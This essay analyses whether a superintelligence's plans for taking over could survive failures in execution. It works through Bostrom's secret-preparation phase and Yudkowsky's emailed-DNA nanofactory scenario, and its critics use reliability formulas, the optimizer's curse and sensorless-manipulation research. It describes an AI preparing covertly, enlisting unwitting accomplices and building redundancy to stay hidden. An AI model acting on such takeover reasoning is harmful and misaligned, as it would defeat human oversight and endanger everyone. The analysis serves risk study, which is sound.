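# Can superior planning produce plans that survive failures in execution?

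## The question, its terms and the basic arithmetic

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a takeover means an AI system gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. Writers who think this possible usually imagine a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at almost every intellectual task, that wins by planning. It works out what people will do, picks a course they cannot stop, and carries it through. Real projects seldom go as planned, because parts break, accomplices lose interest, and opponents do things nobody predicted. For reasons unrelated to AI, engineers and mathematicians have studied whether a good enough planner could get around such trouble by choosing plans that reach the goal even when some steps fail.

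The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a much-discussed version of the claim in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His scenario has four phases. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It becomes better than they are at AI design, and its abilities increase rapidly. It then prepares in secret, and it acts openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. During the secret phase, the AI "develops a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals" using what Bostrom calls its strategizing superpower, a skill at forecasting, prioritising and planning to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom adds that the AI will avoid any plan "so stupid that even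 we present-day humans can foresee" its certain failure, which rules out many science fiction stories in which the humans win.

That condition is much weaker than the word "robust" suggests. It excludes plans whose failure is both foreseeable and certain, but a plan that meets it can still fail from a cause that nobody foresaw. In an endnote, Bostrom allows that the AI might rationally take a gamble that will probably fail. In that case he asks only that it estimate the odds without bias and overlook no better gamble that present-day humans could think of. So the AI chooses at least as well as its best human critic could have advised beforehand. A fully robust plan reaches its goal across most of the ways its steps and assumptions could fail, and whether good advice can produce such a plan depends on how much of what goes wrong can be foreseen.

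On one of two competing views, a superintelligence that planned well would avoid intricate schemes, and people who imagine it carrying one out have misjudged good planning. It would look for a plan with few essential steps and several ways of doing each, and it would allow for its own errors. It could also take its time. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British publisher of philosophy, argues that an AI with no natural lifespan could prefer a restrained, covert strategy over periods that humans hardly think about. The essay supports this by analogy with patience in animals and people, which is suggestive at most.

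On the other view, projects that survive their failures do so mainly because somebody notices the failure and changes course. The information needed for the change often does not exist until the failure has happened, so earlier thought cannot supply it. People who hold this view may accept that the AI is brilliant but doubt whether brilliant planning can replace feedback, meaning information about the results of earlier actions that an actor uses to choose later ones.

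### Three meanings of "plan"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "plan", which covers three different things. Heating a house will do to separate them.

A fixed plan, which control engineers call open-loop, is a sequence of actions set in advance and carried out regardless of the results. A boiler on a timer follows such a plan, burning from six to eight each morning whatever the weather. A contingent plan, or policy, is also set in advance, but it is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. A thermostat follows a plan of this kind. Replanning is making a new plan during execution, after something the old one did not provide for. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat that never arrives, and a householder who had made no provision for this replans by buying an electric heater.

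A fixed plan is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A contingent plan is a function π that chooses each action based on the observations so far, so that aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁). A fixed plan is the special case in which π ignores the observations, so the best contingent plan for a problem is never worse than the best fixed plan, as long as observing has no downside. How much better it is varies greatly between problems.

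A contingent plan can also be very large. If each action can have three visible outcomes, an actor about to take the tenth action may be in any of 3⁹, or 19,683, different situations. Nobody writes out that many instructions, but a good rule can replace them. The thermostat handles every possible sequence of temperatures with a single comparison. Finding such rules is one way a planner might be superior.

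A planner with unlimited computing power and a complete model of the world would gain nothing from replanning, because it could decide in advance what to do in every possible situation. Replanning helps when something happens that the model didn't include, or when there are too many possibilities to think through before starting.

The sceptic's claim is therefore strong against a fixed plan, which cannot respond to anything. It is weaker against a contingent plan, which includes rules for noticing failures and adjusting, so the sceptic must also claim that the failures that matter will fall outside those rules. If the AI can replan as it goes, the sceptic's claim becomes a list of what the AI would need to succeed, such as working sensors, time to react and the freedom to try again, rather than a reason to expect failure.

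Bostrom's scenario contains all three kinds. The secret phase branches, since an AI confined to an isolated computer may either persuade its keepers to give it a connection or break out by hacking. He gives it several routes for acting on the physical world (seizing control of robots and automated laboratories, persuading human collaborators, buying services with money earned online), so losing one need not be fatal. The open attack, in the variant he describes at most length, looks more like a fixed schedule. Tiny weapons spread undetected around the world and activate together at a pre-set moment, which leaves little room for correction if many of them don't work. Elsewhere in the chapter, discussing what an AI would need for technological research, he mentions the ability to deal with "unanticipated bugs and malfunctions", which is replanning. Proving that no fixed plan could survive would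 therefore not refute Bostrom, although defending him by saying that the AI would simply adapt concedes that the plan alone is not enough.

### The arithmetic of unreliable steps

Reliability engineers have standard formulas for systems whose parts sometimes fail, and these also apply to plans built from steps. Here, an execution failure is a step that does not have its intended effect, whether through the actor's own error, chance or an opponent's action.

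Begin with a plan in which every step must work. The handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, calls the corresponding system a series model: the first component to fail brings down the whole, and the components fail independently of one another. The probability of success is then the product of the separate probabilities:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a plan has ten steps that each work 90% of the time, all ten will work only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With three such steps, the figure is 73%. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even when every step looks safe, and most scepticism about elaborate schemes rests on this arithmetic.

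Redundancy, more than one way of achieving a step, changes the picture fast. In a parallel system, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter on reliability, defines it, the system fails only when all the components fail. So one multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the product from one:

P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If one try at a step succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of two independent tries succeeds 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the time. A ten-step plan that allows two such tries at every step succeeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the time.

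| Steps, each try 90% reliable | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

At this failure rate, a plan ten times as long needs only one more try per step to keep the same overall odds. The number of tries needed per step grows with the logarithm of the plan's length, which is the best mathematical support for the planner's side. Retrying the whole plan helps much less than retrying each step, though. Running the ten-step plan twice from the beginning also takes twenty actions, but it raises the chance of success only from 35% to 58%, because one failed step ruins an entire run.

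These figures depend on assumptions that an actual plan may not meet. Engineers worry most about the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose that whatever defeated the first try also defeats the second half the time. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 99%, and the ten-step plan's chance of success drops from 90% to 60%. In the worst case, a common-cause failure, one fault disables all the backups together. Dependence between different steps, however, raises the plan's chance of success. If all ten steps depend on a single unknown, such as whether the AI has understood how some institution works, they succeed or fail together, and the plan's chance is 90% instead of 35%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of many steps to show that a takeover is unlikely has assumed that the steps are independent.

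The formulas also assume that the probabilities are known. A planner that believes its steps are 90% reliable when they are 80% reliable will expect the ten-step plan to work 35% of the time, but it will work only 11% of the time. Allowing two tries at each step softens the effect of this mistake but doesn't remove it, since the planner will expect a 90% success rate and get 66%.

A backup that is used only after a failure requires someone to notice the failure. NIST distinguishes the parallel model, in which all the units run at once, from the standby model, in which the spare stays off until it has to replace a failed unit. Someone who sends the same document by two couriers on the same day is using the parallel model and doesn't need to find out whether either arrived. If they send the second courier only when the first goes missing, they have to find out about the loss, and if they learn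 of only half the losses, the ten-step plan succeeds 57% of the time. They must also still be able to send a second courier, which may not be possible if the first failure has alerted their opponents.

A fixed plan can therefore include parallel backups but not standby ones, because "if A fails, do B" is already a small contingent plan. With a parallel backup for every step, the ten-step plan takes twenty actions, compared with an average of about eleven with standby backups. For an actor trying to stay hidden, each additional action is another chance to be noticed.

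### The Rule of Three

A popular statement of the preference for short plans appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In chapter 24, Draco Malfoy remembers his father taking him to a play about two brilliant schemers and criticizing it afterwards. His father then taught him the Rule of Three, under which a plot that needs more than three different things to happen will never work in real life. Since only a fool would attempt a plot as complicated as the rule allows, "the real limit was two".

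The rule is rough arithmetic. If each step has a 90% chance of success, three steps all succeed 73% of the time, so three is not a special threshold. If each has a 60% chance, which may be more realistic for schemes that depend on other people's decisions, three all succeed 22% of the time and two 36%, and the father's advice looks sound. He limits only the number of things that *must* happen, so a long operation can obey the rule if most of its parts have substitutes. *Planning is for Villains* (2020), a blog post on role-playing games, advises players to depend on no more than two events and keep the rest of the plan flexible enough to adapt to whatever else happens.

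The novel's events do not wholly favor planning, either. Shortly before Draco recalls the rule, Harry wins an important victory over him, months ahead of schedule, and reflects that it had all gone "just as completely made up on the spot". Harry had replanned in response to an observation, seizing the moment when he saw fear on Draco's face.

Draco's father also complained that if the playwright knew what such a clever character would really do, he would be trying to take over the world himself instead of writing a play about it. Bostrom reasons similarly. He calls the details of any takeover scenario unknowable and says that a concrete story can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goal. This is a fair point, and it means that a hole in one story does not refute the general claim, but it also leaves the general claim without an example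 that anyone can examine. People can still examine the kind of problem a plan has to solve: whether uncertainty shrinks or grows as the actions proceed, whether backups fail independently, and whether the planner can try again after a failure.

The argument that a superintelligence could take over depends on the answer to this question. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists as one premise that a seed superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control. Other premises cover what the AI would want, and the argument needs this one to conclude that the AI could get it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked this premise in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He objected that Bostrom infers a large gain in power from a large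 gain in intelligence, on the grounds that humans gained so much from a comparatively small increase in brain size. Davis pointed out that the far larger increase that came before humans brought no such power, so a superintelligence might have as much power over us as a man has over a mouse, or only as much as an elephant has over a mouse.

Davis's objection leaves open what would limit a superintelligence's power. One possible limit is failure in carrying out its plans. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the secret phase. He may well be right if the AI's plans still work when the accomplice misreads an instruction and a supplier sends the wrong part. If they do not, its superior planning does not give it power over anyone.

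## The emailed-DNA scenario: can thinking replace trial and error?

People who think about engineering have criticized one AI takeover story in detail. It comes from "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote the novel with the Rule of Three, on why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He describes what a superintelligence might do with little more than an internet connection. It emails orders for custom DNA to commercial suppliers, then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine what arrives. This produces a microscopic factory, which builds better machines on the same scale. These machines multiply, spread around the world unseen, and kill everyone at the same moment.

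Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky offers his story only as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but it is specific enough for people to check its steps. *Contra EY* (Sokolsky, 2022), a reply posted within about a week, divides the engineering into four steps: design the factory, fit the design to what suppliers can make, design the machines the factory will build, and carry the plan out. There are seven steps if one also counts what the accomplice and the finished machines have to do.

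| Step | Can the AI try again after a failure? |
|---|---|
| 1. Design the factory | Yes, if it finds out that the design was wrong |
| 2. Get suppliers to make the parts | Yes, unless a supplier becomes suspicious |
| 3. Get someone to combine them | Yes, with another person |
| 4. The factory works | Yes, if it learns what went wrong |
| 5. The factory builds the final machines | Yes, on the same condition |
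| 6. The machines multiply and spread unseen | Probably not, since people may find the failed ones |
| 7. They act together and leave nobody able to respond | No |

If each of the seven steps works 90% of the time and all must work on the first attempt, the plan succeeds 48% of the time. If the AI can repeat the first five until they work, only the last two must work on the first attempt, and the plan succeeds 81% of the time. Draco's father would have accepted that plan. But repeating steps takes time, and the AI has to find out why a batch failed from an accomplice who doesn't know what he was making.

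Yudkowsky's scenario includes no failed batches. Sokolsky says its unstated assumption is that the AI designs everything from data people have already collected, then carries out the plan without the trial and error that human inventors need.

### The case for trial and error

Sokolsky argues from the history of technology that inventions take far longer when there is little earlier work to build on. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, and Apple took 290 days to get the iPod from first designs to the shops, but both teams drew on decades of earlier work. The Wright brothers, by contrast, needed four years to build a successful prototype, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced aeroplanes. The atomic bomb came forty years after Einstein's paper on relativity. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before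 it could do without human workers, because until then it would need them to run its experiments.

The evidence doesn't support such a definite number. Sokolsky's list also includes submarines, which took 63 years to go from proof of concept to sinking a warship, but a commenter objected that nobody was pushing hard for them during much of that time. The other intervals also include years of waiting for money, materials and related inventions. These intervals show that new technologies have taken people decades, but not how much of that time went into experiments that even a better mind would have had to run.

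Manufacturing sets a firmer limit. Sokolsky quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who points out that no factory runs entirely without people, and that even a highly automated one can make only certain products until somebody refits it. A chip plant takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. A superintelligence could presumably design faster machines, but somebody would have to build and install them. So an AI that wants to outlive humanity has an eighth requirement, which is to secure its own supply of electricity, chips and spare parts before it kills the people who provide them.

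*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a later post, focuses on the design work. It accepts that a superintelligence could learn from much less data than people need, but denies that it could learn from none. Experienced engineers can often design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but they rely on chips that other people have tested and made predictable when used as specified. Nobody has yet made a comparable stock of parts for molecular machines.

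Simulation might replace the missing tests, since physicists know very precisely the laws that govern matter at that scale. According to the post, no computer can apply those laws exactly to a system as large as a working machine, so scientists use approximations and check them against experiments. A commenter replied that the approximations are already good and improving, and that a designer needs the computationally intensive calculations only for the basic building blocks. That would help a great deal if the blocks behaved the same way once assembled.

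Yudkowsky replied to the post in the comments. He recalled that in 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, a program far short of superintelligence, has since done much of what they thought impossible. At the time, he had claimed only that a superintelligence could find *some* proteins whose folding it could predict, and use just those. This is his best point, because a designer who can choose which proteins to use doesn't need to predict how every protein folds.

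However, AlphaFold is weak evidence that an AI could do without experiments. By Yudkowsky's own description, it found deep patterns in an existing database of proteins, which people had built by experiment. It shows how much a machine can learn from other people's trial and error. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold still makes significant errors, which would compound in a project that allowed only one attempt. But as the arithmetic of redundancy suggests, an AI could prefer designs that tolerate errors in its calculations or correct themselves. Engineers likewise make bridges stronger than their calculations require, and they built good ones long before anyone could calculate the stresses.

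Some critics expect an AI planner to have flaws because every complicated program has bugs and every person has blind spots. Training would remove the flaws that hurt its performance on the tasks it practises, but might leave others. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories, for example, did not weaken his chess. Since nobody trains an AI to conquer the planet, it may be bad at this even if it is excellent at everything its makers test. But companies will train AI systems in strategic planning, persuasion, computer security and running large organisations, and those skills cover much of what a takeover requires. A related argument is that a superintelligence will still fail often because it will keep attempting harder things, at the limit of its ability. That is plausible, but these failures protect people only while defeating them remains near that limit.

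Reed (2026) makes the most developed version of the argument from practice in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its tests without getting much better at anything else. As a small-scale example, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. He argues that skill comes from practising a task, and that for most tasks AI companies have only descriptions and advice to train on. There is plenty of writing about negotiation, for example, but very little of it records, move by move, what negotiators did and what happened next. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help, he argues, if the relevant data don't exist. Simulated practice doesn't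 help either, because an AI that hasn't mastered a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plays rarely and spends weeks preparing his strategy, but about five minutes in, his model of how the game will go is almost worthless. He predicts that a self-improved AI leaving its data centre would have much the same experience. One occasional player's experience is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and Reed himself warns readers that his claims are bombastic. He considers the best reply, that the AI need not know everything beforehand if it can learn extremely fast once it is out. He doubts that anyone could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

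If Reed is right, the danger comes from an AI that has already had practice. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive, and that systems will get the practice they need through long use in ordinary businesses. An AI with that history would have dealt with many suppliers and careless assistants before it wrote to the ones in Yudkowsky's story.

### Substitutes for an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the argument that trial and error is necessary in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that minds running a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1 hour 12 minutes,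 making it only two and a half times as fast. No car could make it more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains. In general, if a project spends a share *f* of its time waiting on physical processes, faster thought can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/*f*.

They go on to argue that clever people can also shorten the hour in the shop, and they list several ways of doing it.

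**Rereading old data.** An AI may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers tested it on new data by photographing stars during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not, and careful thinkers could see that it was right without waiting for the eclipse. The example is fair, and Bayes' rule shows how far it goes. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and old data D,

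P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first ratio on the right shows how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. Newton's and Einstein's theories gave different predictions for Mercury, so old measurements could distinguish them. If two hypotheses predict all the existing data equally well, the ratio is 1, and studying the data more closely can't tell them apart. A video of a falling apple doesn't show that apples attract each other, because the force between two apples is far too weak to appear in it. The scenario depends on whether existing measurements happen to settle how a new kind of machine would behave.

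Careful thinking can sometimes find a faster test. Someone with satellites could check relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks, without waiting years for an eclipse, but this only helps someone who already has satellites. Another example given is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years, finished two years early, and did most of the mapping in its last two years with improved methods. The overall saving is modest. The late acceleration is more impressive, but people had spent more than a decade developing those methods by using them.

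An AI could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones run in parallel. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* tests makes the error √*n* times smaller, so a hundred runs of a test that is ten times less accurate are as good as one run of the accurate test. But averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share. Parallel tests also work poorly when each result determines the next question, because an AI that didn't wait would have to run a version of each test for every possible series of earlier results. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the AI could combine many changes in a single trial and separate their effects by reasoning. But if the trial can only succeed or fail, its result can answer at most one yes-or-no question, however good the analysis.

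The AI might order a device that lets it test faster, either because the device replaces many later orders or because it responds to the AI's instructions directly, without slow human assistants. After that, its experiments could go very quickly. But the AI would first have to get the device working through the slow assistants.

The last suggestion is to skip the test. The AI takes its ten best guesses about how the world works, decides what it would do in each case, and builds something complicated that succeeds whichever guess is right. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers did this with two theories of time when they launched the first GPS satellites. Of all the suggestions, this one most fully replaces feedback with good planning, and it would sometimes work.

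A device built to handle ten guesses about an unknown can work only if one of them is true, and a planner cannot count the possibilities it has failed to imagine. Suppose the ten guesses include the truth 95% of the time. A project with five independent unknowns then has all five covered only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the device may have to cope with 100,000 combinations of guesses. The guesses can also demand incompatible things. The device can try a response to each guess in turn if wrong attempts are harmless, but not if a single wrong attempt makes the project fail.

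All these methods reduce the number of experiments. When they remove an experiment, the AI has to rely on its own estimate of what will happen. An AI that compares a very large number of plans has a particular reason to distrust its estimate for the plan it ranks highest.

### The best-looking plan is worse than it looks

Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This is true even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, because an option often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. The same thing happens when a school gives a prize for the best exam mark and the winner does a little worse next time.

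Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for an estimate and μ for the true value. Let *i** be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the one that is truly best. Then

V(*i**) − μ(*i**) ≥ V(*i**) − μ(*j*) ≥ V(*j*) − μ(*j*)

The left-hand inequality holds because *j*'s true value is at least as high as *i**'s, and the right-hand one holds because *i** has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment on the left therefore can't be negative, and in practice it is nearly always positive.

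How much the best-looking plan is overestimated depends on the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans for a takeover, each with a true 50% chance of working, and the errors in its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to have about an 82% chance of working, though its true chance is still 50%.

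| Plans considered, each truly 50% | Best-looking plan, errors of 10 points | Errors of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 74% |

A superior planner would consider more plans, which increases the exaggeration, but it would also estimate more accurately, which reduces it. Accuracy matters more, because halving the estimation errors halves the exaggeration, while going from a thousand plans to a million increases it by only half.

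Real plans also differ in quality, and the curse is weaker when they do. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced. When the true values were equal, the average disappointment was 0.85 times the standard deviation of the errors. When they were one standard deviation apart, the analyst picked the right option 73% of the time and the average disappointment fell to 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 for that case because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007, which showed that the curse fades more slowly than they had first thought.

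Choosing the plan with the highest estimate also introduces less bias when the estimates share errors. If every plan depends on the same guess about how some technology behaves, a mistake in the guess raises or lowers all the estimates together and gives no plan an unfair lead. This is little help to an actor that can try only once, because if the shared guess was too optimistic, every plan is worse than it looks, including the chosen one.

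Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy, which is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recalls that its author and a colleague published much the same method a year later. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is simple:

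corrected estimate = *m* + *k* × (estimate − *m*), where *k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here *m* is the average true value of the plans, τ is how much their true values vary, and σ is the size of the errors. If the plans are all equally good, τ is zero and every estimate shrinks to the average, which gives the right answer of 50% in the first example. If their true chances vary by 10 points around 50% and the errors are also 10 points, *k* is one half. Among 1,000 plans, the plan with the highest estimate then appears to have a 96% chance of success. The correction lowers this to 73%, which is the plan's true chance on average. So searching through many plans helps, but much less than the uncorrected estimates suggest.

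To make the correction, the planner has to know how large its errors are, and it can't work that out from its list of estimates. Suppose the plans truly vary by 5 points and the errors are 10. The best of 1,000 looks like 86%, and the right correction gives 57%. A planner that believed the variation and the errors were both about 8 points would expect the same spread of estimates, but it would correct 86% to 68%. Estimating each plan again by a different method would reveal only the errors that the methods do not share. The dependable way to measure the errors is to compare past estimates with what happened, and for a technology that nobody has built there are no past results. Ben-Haim raises the same objection to the Bayesian remedy in general, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

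The correction sometimes changes which option to choose, as well as how confident to be in it. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that explains the method, imagined ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label is accurate and reads 50. The other nine may be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the one labeled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the accurately labeled one. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal describes the same effect among charities, where a more uncertain option can rank above a better one. An AI that understood this would be suspicious of plans that rest on untested inventions, because its estimates for them would be the least reliable, and it might well prefer bribery and stolen passwords to microscopic factories.

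Ben-Haim offers a different approach that doesn't need a full set of probabilities. The planner decides what result it requires and picks the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it. For a single plan, this robustness is the estimate minus the requirement, divided by the typical size of the error. Suppose an exotic plan has an estimated 82% chance of success with a typical error of 20 points, and a familiar plan has an estimated 70% chance with a typical error of 5. If the AI requires a 60% chance, the familiar plan is more robust, scoring 2 against 1.1. If it requires 75%, the familiar plan falls short even if its estimate is exactly right, which leaves only the exotic one. Insisting on near-certainty can therefore lead an AI to rely on the plan it understands least.

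A superintelligence would not necessarily be overconfident, since it could also learn Smith and Winkler's correction. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* hoped that the problem would be smaller for a superintelligence than for people, but another expected it to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it. A planner that makes the correction properly will often find that its best untested plan is less safe than it seemed. It can then gamble, wait or run experiments.

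### How many experiments?

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even extremely intelligent reasoners "must occasionally wait for experimental results". A commenter who objected to the one-shot version of the nanotechnology plan agreed that an AI could clearly reduce the number of experiments. Sokolsky expects Yudkowsky's prediction to come true after an AI has spent decades persuading people to hand over their supply chains. Hardly anyone in these exchanges argues that an AI would need as many attempts as people do, or that it would need none.

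They still disagree about the number of attempts and how long each would take. One of Sokolsky's commenters thought that the need for secrecy might slow an AI badly, but that with human cooperation it could do research much faster than humans. An AI that had to hide its purpose would get fewer experiments and worse reports of the results. One that worked openly for a company with good laboratories could run as many experiments as its employer would pay for, as long as nobody recognized their purpose.

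Very few people have tried to estimate how long AI would take to develop a particular technology. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that writers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how hard it would be for AI to develop particular technologies. The group proposes picking one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take. It could name only one public example, a study of how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power.

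Epoch AI defends this kind of calculation with the case of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He got this right without an experiment, 41 years before the first rocket reached space.

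## Orienting parts without sensors: a fixed plan that removes uncertainty

In one kind of factory work, calculation has replaced feedback as well as trial and error. Moulding and stamping machines turn out parts lying at random angles, but assembly machines need every part to face the same way. Many factories use a vibratory bowl feeder, which shakes the parts up a spiral track. Parts lying the wrong way fall back into the bowl and are carried up again. Specialists design these tracks by trial and error, and according to Goldberg's *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (1993), adapting a feeder to a new part can take several months. Goldberg's method needs only the part's shape and less than a second of computing. It produces a list of movements that an ordinary two-jawed robot gripper follows to turn the part to a known angle, without a camera or touch sensor.

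The list is a fixed plan, and nobody ever learns the part's starting angle. Goldberg gives a simple example of how such a plan can reduce uncertainty. A robot is somewhere in an empty square room. It drives north long enough to reach the wall from anywhere, then west long enough to reach the corner. It is now certainly in the northwest corner.

### The tilting tray

Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, used the same effect to orient objects. They dropped a flat object at a random angle into a tray attached to a robot arm. When the arm tilts the tray, the object slides into and along the walls and into corners, and objects that started at different angles can end up at the same one. Their planning program used a simple model of sliding to search for a series of tilts that leaves only one possible orientation. Such a series exists for some objects. In *Nonprehensile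 Manipulation*, part of a robotics textbook, LaValle (2020) describes an early demonstration with an Allen key. The same textbook gives a simpler example in *Gaining Information Without Sensors*, where six tilts of a tray bring a ball to the same spot from any starting position.

Erdmann and Mason ran their programs on a real tray and reported that "sometimes the programs work". They explained that such plans can work because mechanical events replace decisions that would otherwise require observation. A robot with a camera could follow the rule "if the long end points left, push it right". In the tray, the wall pushes the objects instead, and only those that reach it. One could fairly call this feedback from the tray, but no information about the results returns to the robot. A planner can therefore do without such information if it can find surroundings that correct errors by themselves.

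### Goldberg's squeezes

Goldberg used a gripper with two parallel jaws. In a squeeze, the robot sets the gripper at some angle, closes the jaws as far as they will go, and opens them again. As they close, a part with straight edges turns until an edge lies flat against a jaw. A single squeeze therefore reduces the part's possible angles from infinitely many to a few.

When a robot's gripper first squeezes a rectangle one and a half times as long as it is wide, the part ends up either lengthwise or crosswise between the jaws, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot then turns the gripper by 45° and squeezes again. A rectangle of these proportions settles with its long sides against the jaws if it starts within 56.3° of that position. Both possible orientations are now 45° away, so the part settles there from either one. The plan still works if something turns the part by up to 11.3° between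 the squeezes. For a rectangle only 10% longer than it is wide, this margin falls to 2.7°.

For more complicated shapes, Goldberg's algorithm works backwards from the last squeeze. Write *s* for the function that gives a part's angle after a squeeze, and |Θ| for the width of a range of angles Θ. The algorithm first finds the widest range, Θ₁, that one squeeze reduces to a single angle. Then it finds the widest range, Θ₂, that a squeeze makes narrower than Θ₁. It continues with wider and wider ranges that satisfy

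|*s*(Θⱼ₊₁)| < |Θⱼ|

until it reaches one that covers every possible angle, apart from symmetry. To carry out the plan, the robot goes through the ranges from widest to narrowest. Before each squeeze, it turns the gripper so that the angles still possible fit inside the next range.

Goldberg proved that this procedure never gets stuck. Consider all the ranges of some width *h*, one starting at each angle. A squeeze may narrow some of them and widen others, but the changes average zero:

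∫₀ᵀ [*s*(θ + *h*) − *s*(θ) − *h*] dθ = 0

Here *T* is the angle after which the effect of squeezing repeats. If a squeeze changes any of the widths, it must therefore narrow at least one range, and the algorithm can move on to a wider range. If it changes none of them, *h* is an angle of symmetry and the algorithm has finished.

The qualification about symmetry is necessary because a two-jawed gripper has the same shape after half a turn. Squeezing therefore affects a part the same way whether or not the part is first turned by 180°, so two opposite final angles remain possible. Pushing the part with one jaw before each squeeze removes this ambiguity, unless the part itself has rotational symmetry.

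The plans are also short. Goldberg showed that the number of squeezes grows no faster than the square of *n*, the number of sides, and suspected that it grows only in proportion to *n*. Chen and Ierardi (1995) proved him right in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts*. A part with *n* sides needs at most 2*n* − 1 squeezes, so 39 are enough for a twenty-sided part. They also showed that this limit is tight.

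Goldberg's plan is guaranteed to work only if the part behaves as his calculation assumes, which means that it is rigid and flat, moves slowly, stays between the jaws and slides along them without friction. Robots at two American universities carried out plans for a four-sided part and a house-shaped one, using the version that begins with a push. The plans worked as predicted "in almost all trials". Occasionally a part failed to settle during the push, and Goldberg suspected that the push was too short or that he had misjudged the part's centre of mass.

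### Four states and nine actions

Computer scientists study the same effect in automata, which have no geometry. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states, and each action takes each state to exactly one next state. A reset word is a sequence of actions that brings the automaton to the same state no matter which state it starts in.

A standard example, named after the mathematician Jan Černý, has states 0, 1, 2 and 3. Action *a* moves each state to the next in a cycle, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 0. Action *b* sends state 3 to 0 and leaves the others alone. The word *b aaa b aaa b* then works as follows:

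| Starting state | After *b* | After *aaa* | After *b* | After *aaa* | After *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of possible states | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

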